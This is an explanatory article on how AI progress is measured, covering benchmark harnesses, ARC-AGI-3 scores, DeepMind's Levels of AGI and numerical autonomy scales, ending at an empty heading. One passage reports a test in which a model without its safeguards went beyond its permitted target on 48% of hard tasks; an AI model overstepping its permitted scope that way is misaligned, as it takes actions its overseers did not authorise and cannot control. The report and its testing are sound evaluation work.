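# Frameworks for tracking the progress of artificial intelligence

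## What frameworks for tracking AI measure

A framework for tracking artificial intelligence is a fixed way of describing what AI systems can do, so that people can compare one system with another, and this year's systems with last year's. Researchers, companies and governments use these frameworks to assess how capable a system is, in which domains (such as mathematics, memory or operating a computer), and how fast both are changing. Most frameworks are better for one of these purposes than for the others. For example, a framework that rates systems by level can omit how fast the field is advancing, and a chart that shows rapid progress may cover only programming.

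People cannot observe an AI system's ability directly, only how it scores on a test on a particular day, with particular software around it. Most of what the frameworks offer, including dated forecasts and legal duties, is based on these scores. Much of the basic vocabulary therefore exists to separate the part of a score that comes from the system from the part that comes from the test.

### From single tests to tracking projects

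The early proposals were single tests. In the imitation game, which Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The AGI Society, which studies artificial general intelligence (AGI), lists many later tests in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it originates something its designers cannot explain, and the Nilsson Employment Test if it can do the jobs people are paid to do. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. The society concludes that no generally accepted empirical test for it exists.

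Games provided another kind of milestone. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. These results had clear dates and winners, but games became less useful as measurements because once a program beats every human, further games against humans yield almost no information. A win at Go also doesn't show whether any system can do an unrelated task, such as reading a contract.

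Continuous tracking across many tasks began in the late 2010s. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, started its AI progress measurement project, a public repository of problems and metrics from the research literature that anyone could contribute to. Stanford's AI Index, an annual report that combines benchmark results with figures on publications and investment, first appeared the same year. In December 2018 the European Commission launched AI Watch, a service that monitors the development, uptake and impact of AI for Europe. Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez (2020), in *AI Watch*, described part of its method. They complained that research groups were rushing for breakthroughs on particular benchmarks with massive data and computing power, and that policymakers had no way of telling what AI could do as a result. They wanted evidence about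 abilities, but the field mostly had evidence about tasks, and it still does.

### Five forms of answer

Some frameworks sort systems into *levels*, a small number of ordered grades. An informal scale for game-playing programs runs from sub-human through par-human and high-human to super-human, and chess engines are rated super-human. Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a more careful scale for general systems. Levels are easy to understand, but they don't show improvement within a grade, even when it is large.

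A *profile* keeps a separate score for each domain. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions, here with tools). Together these scores form a crude profile, but they do not show that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer, because the tests differ in difficulty and a percentage point on one does not correspond to a fixed number of points on another.

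A framework needs a *scale* to express results in a common unit. In chess, for example, a player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should earn about 76% of the possible score in their games, whoever the two players are. Statisticians build comparable scales for language models by combining results from many tests.

A *trend* describes change over time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It then estimates how many months that length takes to double.

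Finally, a *threshold* attaches a consequence to a stated level of capability. Several AI companies have safety policies that require certain safeguards before a model is released if tests indicate that it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Errors in these tests matter more than errors on a leaderboard because they could lead a company to release a dangerous model without those safeguards.

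### Capability, performance, propensity, deployment

*Capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions. *Performance* is how well it does a given task, often relative to people. The two often differ, as in a case from July 2026. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model reached 38.3% after engineers switched on two settings in the surrounding software. The model had not changed, so the 13.3% had understated what it could do. Because a better set-up may raise a score, a low one is weak evidence that a system cannot do something. High scores are much better evidence of capability, unless the answers or close variants of them leaked into the system's training.

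*Propensity* is what a system tends to do. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Testing its own models, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in production, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Even if accurate, the 0% describes only what Astra tends to do in those situations. It is not evidence that Astra is unable to go beyond its permitted target, and a more capable model could have the lower rate.

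*Deployment* is the actual use of a system, and it can lag far behind capability. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and Astra was used to formalize and verify it. According to AGI Society, anyone keeping records should not treat what several of a company's systems did together as a demonstrated capability of any one of them.

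A *model* is the trained network. Testers nearly always run a larger system made up of the model and a *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and limits that surround the model during the test. The harness can contribute a lot to the result. In one ARC-AGI-3 set-up, GPT-6 Astra could run code in a sandbox, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of guards. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore treats the results of those runs as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who took the same test had no code interpreter.

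### Benchmarks, baselines and what they are supposed to measure

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a good example because its designers explained their choices so fully. Each task is a turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions a player needs when playing a game for the first time, without counting any reasoning between moves.

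According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule at launch was to divide the human player's number of actions on a level by the AI's, square the result, and cap it at 1. Squaring penalizes extra actions heavily. If the human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI earns 1% for that level instead of 10%. Later levels also count for more. A total score of 60% therefore does not mean that the AI solved 60% of the games.

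The human in that formula is the *human baseline*, meaning the measured results of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Stating the group matters because ARC-AGI-3 has several human figures that seem to conflict. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the environments, but OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public tasks. These can both be true because the 100% means that people solved every game, while the 48% comes from the squared formula, whose baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. Somebody who needs 1.4 times as many moves as that player scores 1/1.4², or about 51%. In September, when ARC Prize compared Astra with people, it described the baseline as the median number of actions among players who completed the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. That median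 leaves out everyone who gave up, so it is a somewhat tougher standard than "the typical person".

*Saturation* occurs when the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. The first ARC benchmark, a set of grid puzzles from 2019, remained difficult for years. The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which only matched earlier top scores. The test can still be used to identify weak models, but it now provides little information about the strongest ones.

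High scores also raise the question of *construct validity*, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The ARC series is supposed to test how well a system handles novelty, but the foundation's own paper casts doubt on whether the first two versions still do. While reasoning about one task, Google's Gemini 3 matched the integers in the puzzle to the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. The foundation concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. If so, part of the score reflects familiarity with ARC.

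Opus 5's score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, may also reflect training on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles that Guanghan Ning maintains, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and scored below it when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one person's benchmark and cannot show what data Anthropic used.

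### What goes into a score

Fabricio Costa has a compact way of writing all this down. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a preprint that audits the public record of AI progress up to 12 August 2026, treats a score as an observation made under particular conditions and not as a property of the model. With the labels for model and date left out, his equation is

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta;\; p,\, r,\, j) + \varepsilon$$

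- $Y$ is the score that a given model obtained on a given date.
- $\theta$ is the model's underlying ability at that date, which nobody observes. Costa allows it to have several dimensions.
- $b$ and $v$ are the benchmark and its version. The choice of tasks within a version matters as well: with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% on the tasks behind the official leaderboard, which ARC Prize does not publish.
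- $p$ is the protocol, meaning the prompts and the harness.
- $r$ is the budget of computing power during the test. Within one harness, Astra went from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort.
- $j$ is the judge or scoring rule, such as the squared ratio of actions.
- $h$ is the function that turns ability into a score under those conditions. It need not be a straight line, and near saturation it is almost flat.
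- $\varepsilon$ is error. ARC Prize publishes the result of a single run and does not average over several, so the luck of that run stays in the figure.

Costa does not estimate any of these terms. He calls the equation an accounting identity, and it helps make assumptions visible. If the best score on a benchmark rises by 30 points in a year, ability may have risen, or testers may have moved to a better harness or a larger budget. The score alone does not show which. Attributing the rise to $\theta$ requires holding the other terms constant or measuring what they contribute.

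The equation also puts the harness in $p$, outside the ability under study. That suits a researcher who wants to compare models, but a customer who will only use the model inside a finished product might reasonably count the harness as part of the system whose ability is being measured. Much of the argument over Astra's results was about whether to count it that way.

### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published scores for it on ARC-AGI-3 of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. Both runs used the same model, unpublished tasks and scoring rule, and differed mainly in how they handled memory. In the Standard harness, which is identical for every company's models, the model writes notes and selects which ones the software carries forward. The Provider Adapter uses features the model's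 developer designed for long sessions. For Astra, these preserve its private reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it grows too long.

OpenAI had described why this matters in its July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness seriously handicapped the model for a test of learning from experience. It discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each move with only a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

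The two headline scores differ in a second respect, which most retellings omitted. The 62.7% comes from a run at maximum reasoning effort and the 99.9% from a run at the setting two steps lower. ARC Prize printed the results for every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost in US dollars, Standard | Cost in US dollars, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26,098 | 17,332 |
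| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37,317 | 18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40,705 | 18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48,090 | 19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38,166 | 21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49,791 | 23,457 |

At maximum effort in both harnesses the gap is 35.9 points, and at high effort it is 45.1. So the harness accounts for the difference, and the mismatch in effort does not. Nor did the adapter win by spending more, since it was cheaper in every row. (All twelve runs cost more than 10,000 dollars, which is where ARC Prize's published testing policy caps a run. A written protocol is not always the protocol in force.)

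The scores in the adapter column are also saturated. All six fall between 96.7% and 99.9%, too close together to establish from single runs whether more reasoning helps. With the Standard harness, scores on the same benchmark span 45 points, but they don't rise consistently with reasoning effort. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and it is unclear from one run at each setting whether that was chance.

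Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with the official scores of Claude Opus 5 (30.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%). The most widely spread comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. Sol's 38.3% with retained reasoning would be a better comparison for the 99.9%, but Sol earned it on the public tasks, so those two scores are not directly comparable either.

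The 99.9% result is evidence of what Astra can do with the memory features its developer intended it to have. This matters in practice because, as TNW point out, any developer can call those features. Testing with them is probably also better for comparing Astra with people, who remember on each move what they were thinking on the last one. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96.0% of levels.

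ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every provider alike, and because a future AGI ought to manage with it. OpenAI replies that evaluations rarely measure a model in isolation, and recommends testing with the settings people use in practice. Both positions are reasonable, but an identical interface does not guarantee every model an equal chance. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning may lose more performance in the Standard harness than a rival does. The scoring rule also squares the ratio of actions, so a model that halves its number of actions on a level can quadruple its score there. The jump from 7.8% to 62.7% is good evidence that Astra plays these games far better than Sol under this interface, but not that Astra is eight times as capable.

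ARC Prize declined to claim that either score showed AGI had arrived, though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought it had. The games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, and ARC Prize had warned when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI.

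## Levels of performance and generality

The term AGI has no fixed meaning, so Brockman and ARC Prize could agree on every score GPT-6 Astra earned and still disagree about whether it is AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to define the term. It replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with two others: how well the system performs compared with people, and over how wide a range of tasks.

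Morris and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", and their note on the new version mentions only one other change, a new title that ICML had required. The text still describes language models as they stood in September 2023, so the table's "not yet achieved" for the higher levels of AGI is a judgement from 2023 and does not show how they would rate a model from 2025 or 2026.

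### Six principles

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions of AGI, or of something close to it, to work out what a usable definition needs. They first decided to consider what a system can do and ignore how it does it, which leaves open whether the system is conscious or resembles the human brain. Some earlier definitions had required one of these, but researchers have no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness, and current language models succeed without learning the way people do.

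The second principle is that AGI requires both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a huge variety of tasks. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is crucial, but they object that a system that can write code or do mathematics without being reliably correct doesn't yet perform well enough for its breadth to count.

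Third, *Levels of AGI* says the tasks should be cognitive, not physical. Robots lagged behind language models at the time, and the paper doesn't require a system to have a body to qualify as AGI, although physical skills would make it more general. It does require metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask a person for help. Nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use, so a general system has to be able to learn.

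The fourth principle is to judge a system by its potential, whether or not it has been deployed. A system might be able to do an accountant's job but be legally barred from doing it. If AGI required machines to have replaced a given share of workers, this system wouldn't qualify, despite its ability. The fifth principle is that tests should have *ecological validity*, meaning that they resemble tasks people value in the real world, whether that value is economic, social or artistic. Researchers are tempted to use tests that are easy to score automatically, but these can miss the skills people would want from an AGI.

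Finally, Morris and colleagues want progress toward AGI defined in stages rather than by a single endpoint. They model the stages on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which gave regulators and companies a shared vocabulary long before any car could drive itself everywhere. Stages also let them place rival definitions of AGI on one scale, where two people who both say that AGI has arrived may mean systems three levels apart. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition falls at Level 1. Level 2 best matches several others, including the one that DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg helped popularize (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do). Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", to Level 4.

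### The matrix

The framework is a table with six rows for performance and two columns for generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. These are the standards and most of the examples from 2023:

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | people doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
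| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU (a rule-based program from 1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | none in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none in 2023 |
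| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish | none in 2023 (artificial superintelligence) |

From Level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, the comparison group includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system receives the highest level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some.

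Morris and colleagues therefore classified the chatbots of 2023 as both narrow and general systems. As narrow systems, the chatbots were judged Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code. As general systems, they were placed at Level 1, Emerging, because that was their level on most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right.

*Levels of AGI* calls these placements approximate, and its rating of DALL-E 2 shows how approximate they can be. The paper rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better images than most people can draw. But the standard for Expert is the 90th percentile of *skilled* adults, and most people are not skilled at drawing. Outperforming the general public is weak evidence of how DALL-E 2 compares with trained illustrators.

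DALL-E 2 also brings the fourth and fifth principles into conflict. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users don't know how to write effective prompts. A benchmark that measures potential would use an expert's prompts, while one that approximates everyday use would use prompts from ordinary users. Morris and colleagues want benchmarks to do both, but they don't say which rating to use when the two differ.

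### How many tasks are "most"?

Imagine a system that reaches the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 40% of cognitive tasks, the 60th percentile on 15%, and the 30th percentile on the remaining 45%. To find its level, let $S(q)$ be the share of tasks on which it reaches at least percentile $q$:

$$S(50) = 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55, \qquad S(90) = 0.40, \qquad S(99) = 0$$

The system reaches the 50th percentile on 55% of tasks, so it is Competent if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging if "most" means 80%. Two assessors with identical data could therefore put it on different levels. This matters because Morris and colleagues say that Competent AGI matches many earlier ideas of AGI and might set off rapid social change, while they classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI in 2023.

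"Levels of AGI" doesn't settle what share of a benchmark a system must pass to earn a level. One passage gives the level to a system that passes the "majority" of a future benchmark. A few lines later, the researchers expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. They mention 90% only as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set, and they call the right share an open research question.

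*Levels of AGI* also gives a rule for refusing a level: it is enough to identify tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. An imaginary system with 45% of its results below the median would pass by the majority rule and fail by this one. The most sensible reading is probably that testers should keep looking for failures and award the level once the remaining ones are rare and odd. That favours requiring a system to reach the level on a share of tasks much closer to 90% than to 50%.

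Even when the required share of tasks is agreed, the levels can rank systems strangely. A steadier system than the imaginary one might reach the 55th percentile on every task. Under the 80% rule, the steady system would be Competent and the uneven imaginary one Emerging, although the uneven one does better on 55% of tasks. Whether this ranking is fair depends on the system's purpose. Someone who wants to replace an office worker entirely would prefer the steady system, because the job includes tasks that the uneven one does badly. A research laboratory might pay for the uneven system because it reaches the 95th percentile on 40% of tasks, and give the rest to people.

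For safety, which strengths a system has can matter more than how many it has. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning, an order that its level doesn't show. They recommend that each model's documentation set out its mix of performance levels, which would be a large improvement. For the imaginary system, this would mean publishing the three values of $S$ above, which people could read without first deciding what "most" means.

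### Which tasks, and compared with whom?

Calculating the share of tasks a system can do requires a list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues don't provide one. They argue that choosing the tasks is a complex job that should involve many organizations and disciplines, and that nobody could list everything a general intelligence might do. They propose a *living benchmark*, with a procedure for generating and agreeing on new tasks. It would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and learning, and include open-ended tasks that people have to judge.

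This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the framework is unfinished, but a living benchmark makes progress harder to track. Suppose the imaginary system faces 100 tasks and reaches the median on 55. The organizers then add ten tasks on which it falls below the median. It now reaches the median on 55 of 110, exactly half, and loses the Competent rating under the "more than half" rule even though the system hasn't changed. The organizers could avoid this by fixing a weight for each area of ability, so that ten extra tasks in one area only make the estimate for that area more precise, but someone would then have to justify the weights.

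A system's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. If it outperforms 600 of 1,000 adults who can do some task, it is at the 60th percentile. If the testers count only the best 500 as skilled, the system outperforms only 100 of them and falls to the 20th percentile. Who counts as skilled is fairly clear for fluency in English, but much less clear for giving financial advice or proving theorems, where the group could be everyone who has taken a course or only people who do it for a living.

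Another choice is whether people in the comparison may use AI tools themselves. Morris and colleagues think the answer may vary from task to task. They point out that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety features isn't a very informative way to judge whether the car is safe enough, because real drivers have those features. If the same reasoning were applied to office work, the human standard would rise as AI tools spread, and a system's percentile could fall partly because people had learned to use it well.

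Without an agreed benchmark, whoever rates a system must make all of these choices. *Levels of AGI* says that classifying systems unambiguously will require a standardized benchmark, and aims to clarify what it should measure. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), calls the levels a first step and adds a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should be able to match.

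### Degrees of generality

Performance has five grades above "No AI", but generality has only two columns. A program that plays one board game and a self-driving car both go in the narrow column, although the car has to deal with a far greater variety of situations. Morris and colleagues say that a car able to drive itself under all conditions would probably count as Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI. An assistant that could do everything in a law office and nothing outside it would be awkward to place in either column. A narrow system that slowly gains new skills shows no progress in generality until it qualifies as general.

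Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree and divide it into five grades. It is one of four dimensions they use to describe AI agents, along with autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can affect its surroundings) and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. They rate a system on each dimension separately and call the result its agentic profile. They profile AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with access to tools, and Waymo's self-driving car as examples.

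With grades, an evaluator can record that a system has become broader without claiming that it has become general. The term AGI also encourages people to assume that a general system must act on its own. Morris and colleagues guard against this confusion by rating autonomy on a separate scale.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five grades make the measure finer, but they have four boundaries where the matrix had one, and setting each boundary still requires deciding which tasks count and how many a system must do well. The grades are most useful for comparing systems that differ widely, such as a Go program and a general assistant. Two chatbots from rival companies would probably receive the same grade, so comparing them would still require test results.

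### Stages and numerical gates

OpenAI's scale, which became public in July 2024, has five stages, each describing a kind of activity. Chatbots converse, reasoners solve problems, agents take actions, innovators help with invention, and AI at the last stage, organizations, does the work of a whole organization. Fortune (2024) noted how different this was from DeepMind's list, which doesn't include the work of an organization.

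The stages are easy to remember, and unlike percentiles, they distinguish doing a series of tasks well from running a company, which also involves deciding what the tasks are and coordinating the people or programs that do them. But they have serious gaps as a measure of progress. No stage has a defined standard of performance or range of tasks, so a system that completes one action in ten might or might not count as an agent. The order is also doubtful, since a model could become an innovator before it was a dependable agent, for example by helping mathematicians find new proofs while still struggling to book a flight.

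Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, complained that ladders of this kind are descriptive and tried to build one with numbers. (The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by the energy they can harness.) Chojecki's Autonomous AI scale, or AAI, scores a system from 0 to 1 on each of ten axes. Each level then has *gates*, minimum scores that a system must reach:

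| Axis | What it measures | AAI-2 | AAI-3 | AAI-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | actions in a row without human intervention | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | share of task families done to a set standard | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Planning | length of the chains of dependent steps completed | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Memory | retention and retrieval of facts over days | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Tool economy | range of tools used successfully as interfaces change | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
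| Self-revision | gains from changes the system makes to itself | above 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Sociality | gain from several agents cooperating on the same budget | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Embodiment | reliability and safety of robots | optional | optional | optional |
| World model | accuracy of the probabilities it states | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Economic throughput | acceptable tasks completed per dollar | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

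AAI-0 is fixed automation that follows a script, and AAI-1 is a language model that can plan a little and use a few tools. AAI-2 is "self-improving AI", AAI-3 is "baby AGI" and AAI-4 is full AGI. Beyond the scores in the table, Chojecki requires evidence that gains last and that the system can extend itself. At AAI-2, for example, a system must keep at least 80% of its original capability for seven days, without repairs, while websites and software libraries change. At AAI-3, it must find a new kind of tool, install it, and do measurably better on tasks that need it. Testers then remove the tool to check that the improvement disappears, which would indicate that the tool caused it.

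On this scale, the imaginary system from earlier scores 0.55 for generality, which is enough for AAI-3 and far short of AAI-4. This assumes that the system's percentages apply to families of tasks, that the standard for each family is the median skilled adult, and that the axis simply runs from no families to all of them. The scale avoids disputes over the word "most", but people can still dispute the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.90, which Chojecki presents as defaults that particular fields may tighten. The 0.90 threshold also isn't entirely consistent with his written definition of AAI-4, which requires parity with human professionals on *all* families of tasks. A system could score 0.90 and still fail two families out of twenty.

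Chojecki also combines the axes into a single index, a weighted geometric mean:

$$C = \Big(\prod_x x^{w_x}\Big)^{1/\sum_x w_x}$$

Here $x$ runs over the axis scores and $w_x$ is the weight of each. The geometric mean is a sensible choice because it keeps high scores from masking a serious weakness. With equal weights, nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give an index of about 0.72, while the ordinary average would be 0.82.

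A single score of zero makes the whole product zero, and Chojecki's definitions of AAI-0 and AAI-1 both include a self-revision score of 0. The index is therefore 0 for every system at those levels, from a simple script to an excellent assistant that doesn't modify itself, so it can't track progress until a system begins to improve itself.

Self-improvement is also where the scale differs most from DeepMind's. Chojecki measures it with a coefficient $\kappa$, the increase in the index for each unit of resources that the system chooses to spend. AAI-4 requires $\kappa$ to stay above a threshold $\kappa^*$ across domains. He leaves the value of $\kappa^*$ to be published before each assessment, so one of the most important gates has no fixed value yet. A more basic problem is that a system could outperform professionals at every cognitive task and still not be AGI on this scale, because it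 didn't rewrite itself. Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills, a much weaker condition that ordinary people meet. The economic gate is another difference, since cheaper computing could raise a system's level without changing its abilities.

He also offers a theorem that, under certain conditions, an AAI-3 system will reach AAI-4 and then AAI-5, which he calls superintelligence, in a finite time. The conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions, one of which is that every axis below its threshold keeps rising by at least some fixed amount for each unit of resources. If planning stands at 0.7, its threshold is 0.9 and each unit adds at least 0.01, then 20 units are enough. The mathematics is fine, but the theorem assumes that real systems would keep improving at a steady minimum rate, which is what people dispute when they argue over runaway self-improvement.

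*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a follow-up to this approach, replaces the single index with a separate score for each family of abilities. Each score is the system's worst result on any group of tests in that family. A system that scores 0.9 on two groups of reasoning tests and 0.4 on a third gets 0.4 for reasoning. To reach a level, a system has to meet the threshold in every family. This makes it hard to earn a level by choosing favourable tests, but one badly designed test can hold a good system back.

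These numerical scales are better specified than DeepMind's matrix, but so far they are mostly designs. Chojecki uses synthetic experiments to illustrate where current systems would fall, so his paper has no measured ratings to compare with DeepMind's 2023 ratings.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

The dispute over Astra in September 2026 is a good test of these scales because the facts were unusually public. The AGI Society found that there is no accepted test for AGI, so whether Astra qualifies depends on the definition.

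Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that broad ability is enough for AGI. By that definition, the loosest, Brockman was right that AGI had arrived, but the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI too. OpenAI's own charter is much stricter and requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. None of the results that OpenAI or ARC Prize reported for Astra measures that. Expert mathematics is a small part of the economy, and most jobs don't involve puzzle games. OpenAI's test of operating a computer is closer to ordinary work, but a success rate doesn't show how Astra compares with the people who do that work now.

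Judging whether Astra has reached Competent AGI on DeepMind's matrix requires comparing it with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and public benchmarks mostly don't report that comparison. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest. With its developer's memory features, Astra beat the median finisher on nearly every level, and people who finish a level are plausibly the "skilled" ones. This is good evidence of at least Competent performance at learning unfamiliar puzzle games. It covers one of the metacognitive skills that Morris and colleagues require, but only in one kind of setting. ARC Prize gives a similar reason for caution.

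My reading of the older criteria would add a demand for reliability, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has built into his definition.

Gary Marcus defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as intelligence that is flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Morris and colleagues discuss the five tasks he proposed to test for it: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form.

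Astra has shown some ability at the last of these tasks, since OpenAI used it to formalize the proposed Navier–Stokes solution. The kitchen task requires a body, so a system could be excused from it under DeepMind's third principle. Writing the bug-free program requires reliability, and an average benchmark score is weak evidence of that. A system that gets 95% of steps right will still usually fail at a 50-step job if its errors are independent, because its chance of getting every step right is only about 8% (0.95 to the power of 50). Morris and colleagues add that passing all five tasks might not be sufficient for AGI, although failing some of them may count against it.

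The published scores are even less useful for placing Astra on Chojecki's scale. That scale depends on whether Astra can maintain itself for weeks, extend its own tools and improve without human help, and a game lasting a few hundred moves doesn't test any of that. The evidence supports the claim that Astra is far ahead of the models DeepMind rated in 2023, but it doesn't establish which level of AGI Astra has reached. Anyone who names a level is relying on their own assumptions about the missing tasks and comparison groups.

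### Judging the definitions

If the same system can be AGI by one definition and not by another, it makes sense to assess the definitions too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes scoring a definition on five criteria for how well it could serve as a basis for public decisions. The next step is an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it.

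He sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement: performance on tasks, replacement of human labour, a place in an ordered set of categories, a profile of mental abilities like those measured by human intelligence tests, or efficiency in learning new skills. The sixth position is that no yes-or-no verdict is worth giving.

Aguilera Briones applied six definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance could support the claim. Those based on categories, mental abilities or learning efficiency did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He concludes that the definitions measure different quantities, so better data about the systems won't necessarily make them agree.

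That conclusion seems right, but the individual verdicts are less secure. Working alone, he chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, and he says independent people still need to apply the procedure. He also relied on sources from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on the ARC benchmark he cites solved 24% of the private puzzles. Astra's results on the benchmark's successor might lead a supporter of the learning-efficiency definition to answer differently today.

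The audit is the more original part. OpenAI's president has an obvious interest in the claim that OpenAI has built AGI, and Google DeepMind has an interest in a scale on which its own systems will be rated. Such an interest makes a definition less suitable as a public standard unless somebody independent can certify the result, though, as Aguilera Briones says, it doesn't make the definition false.

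### Should AGI be the goal?

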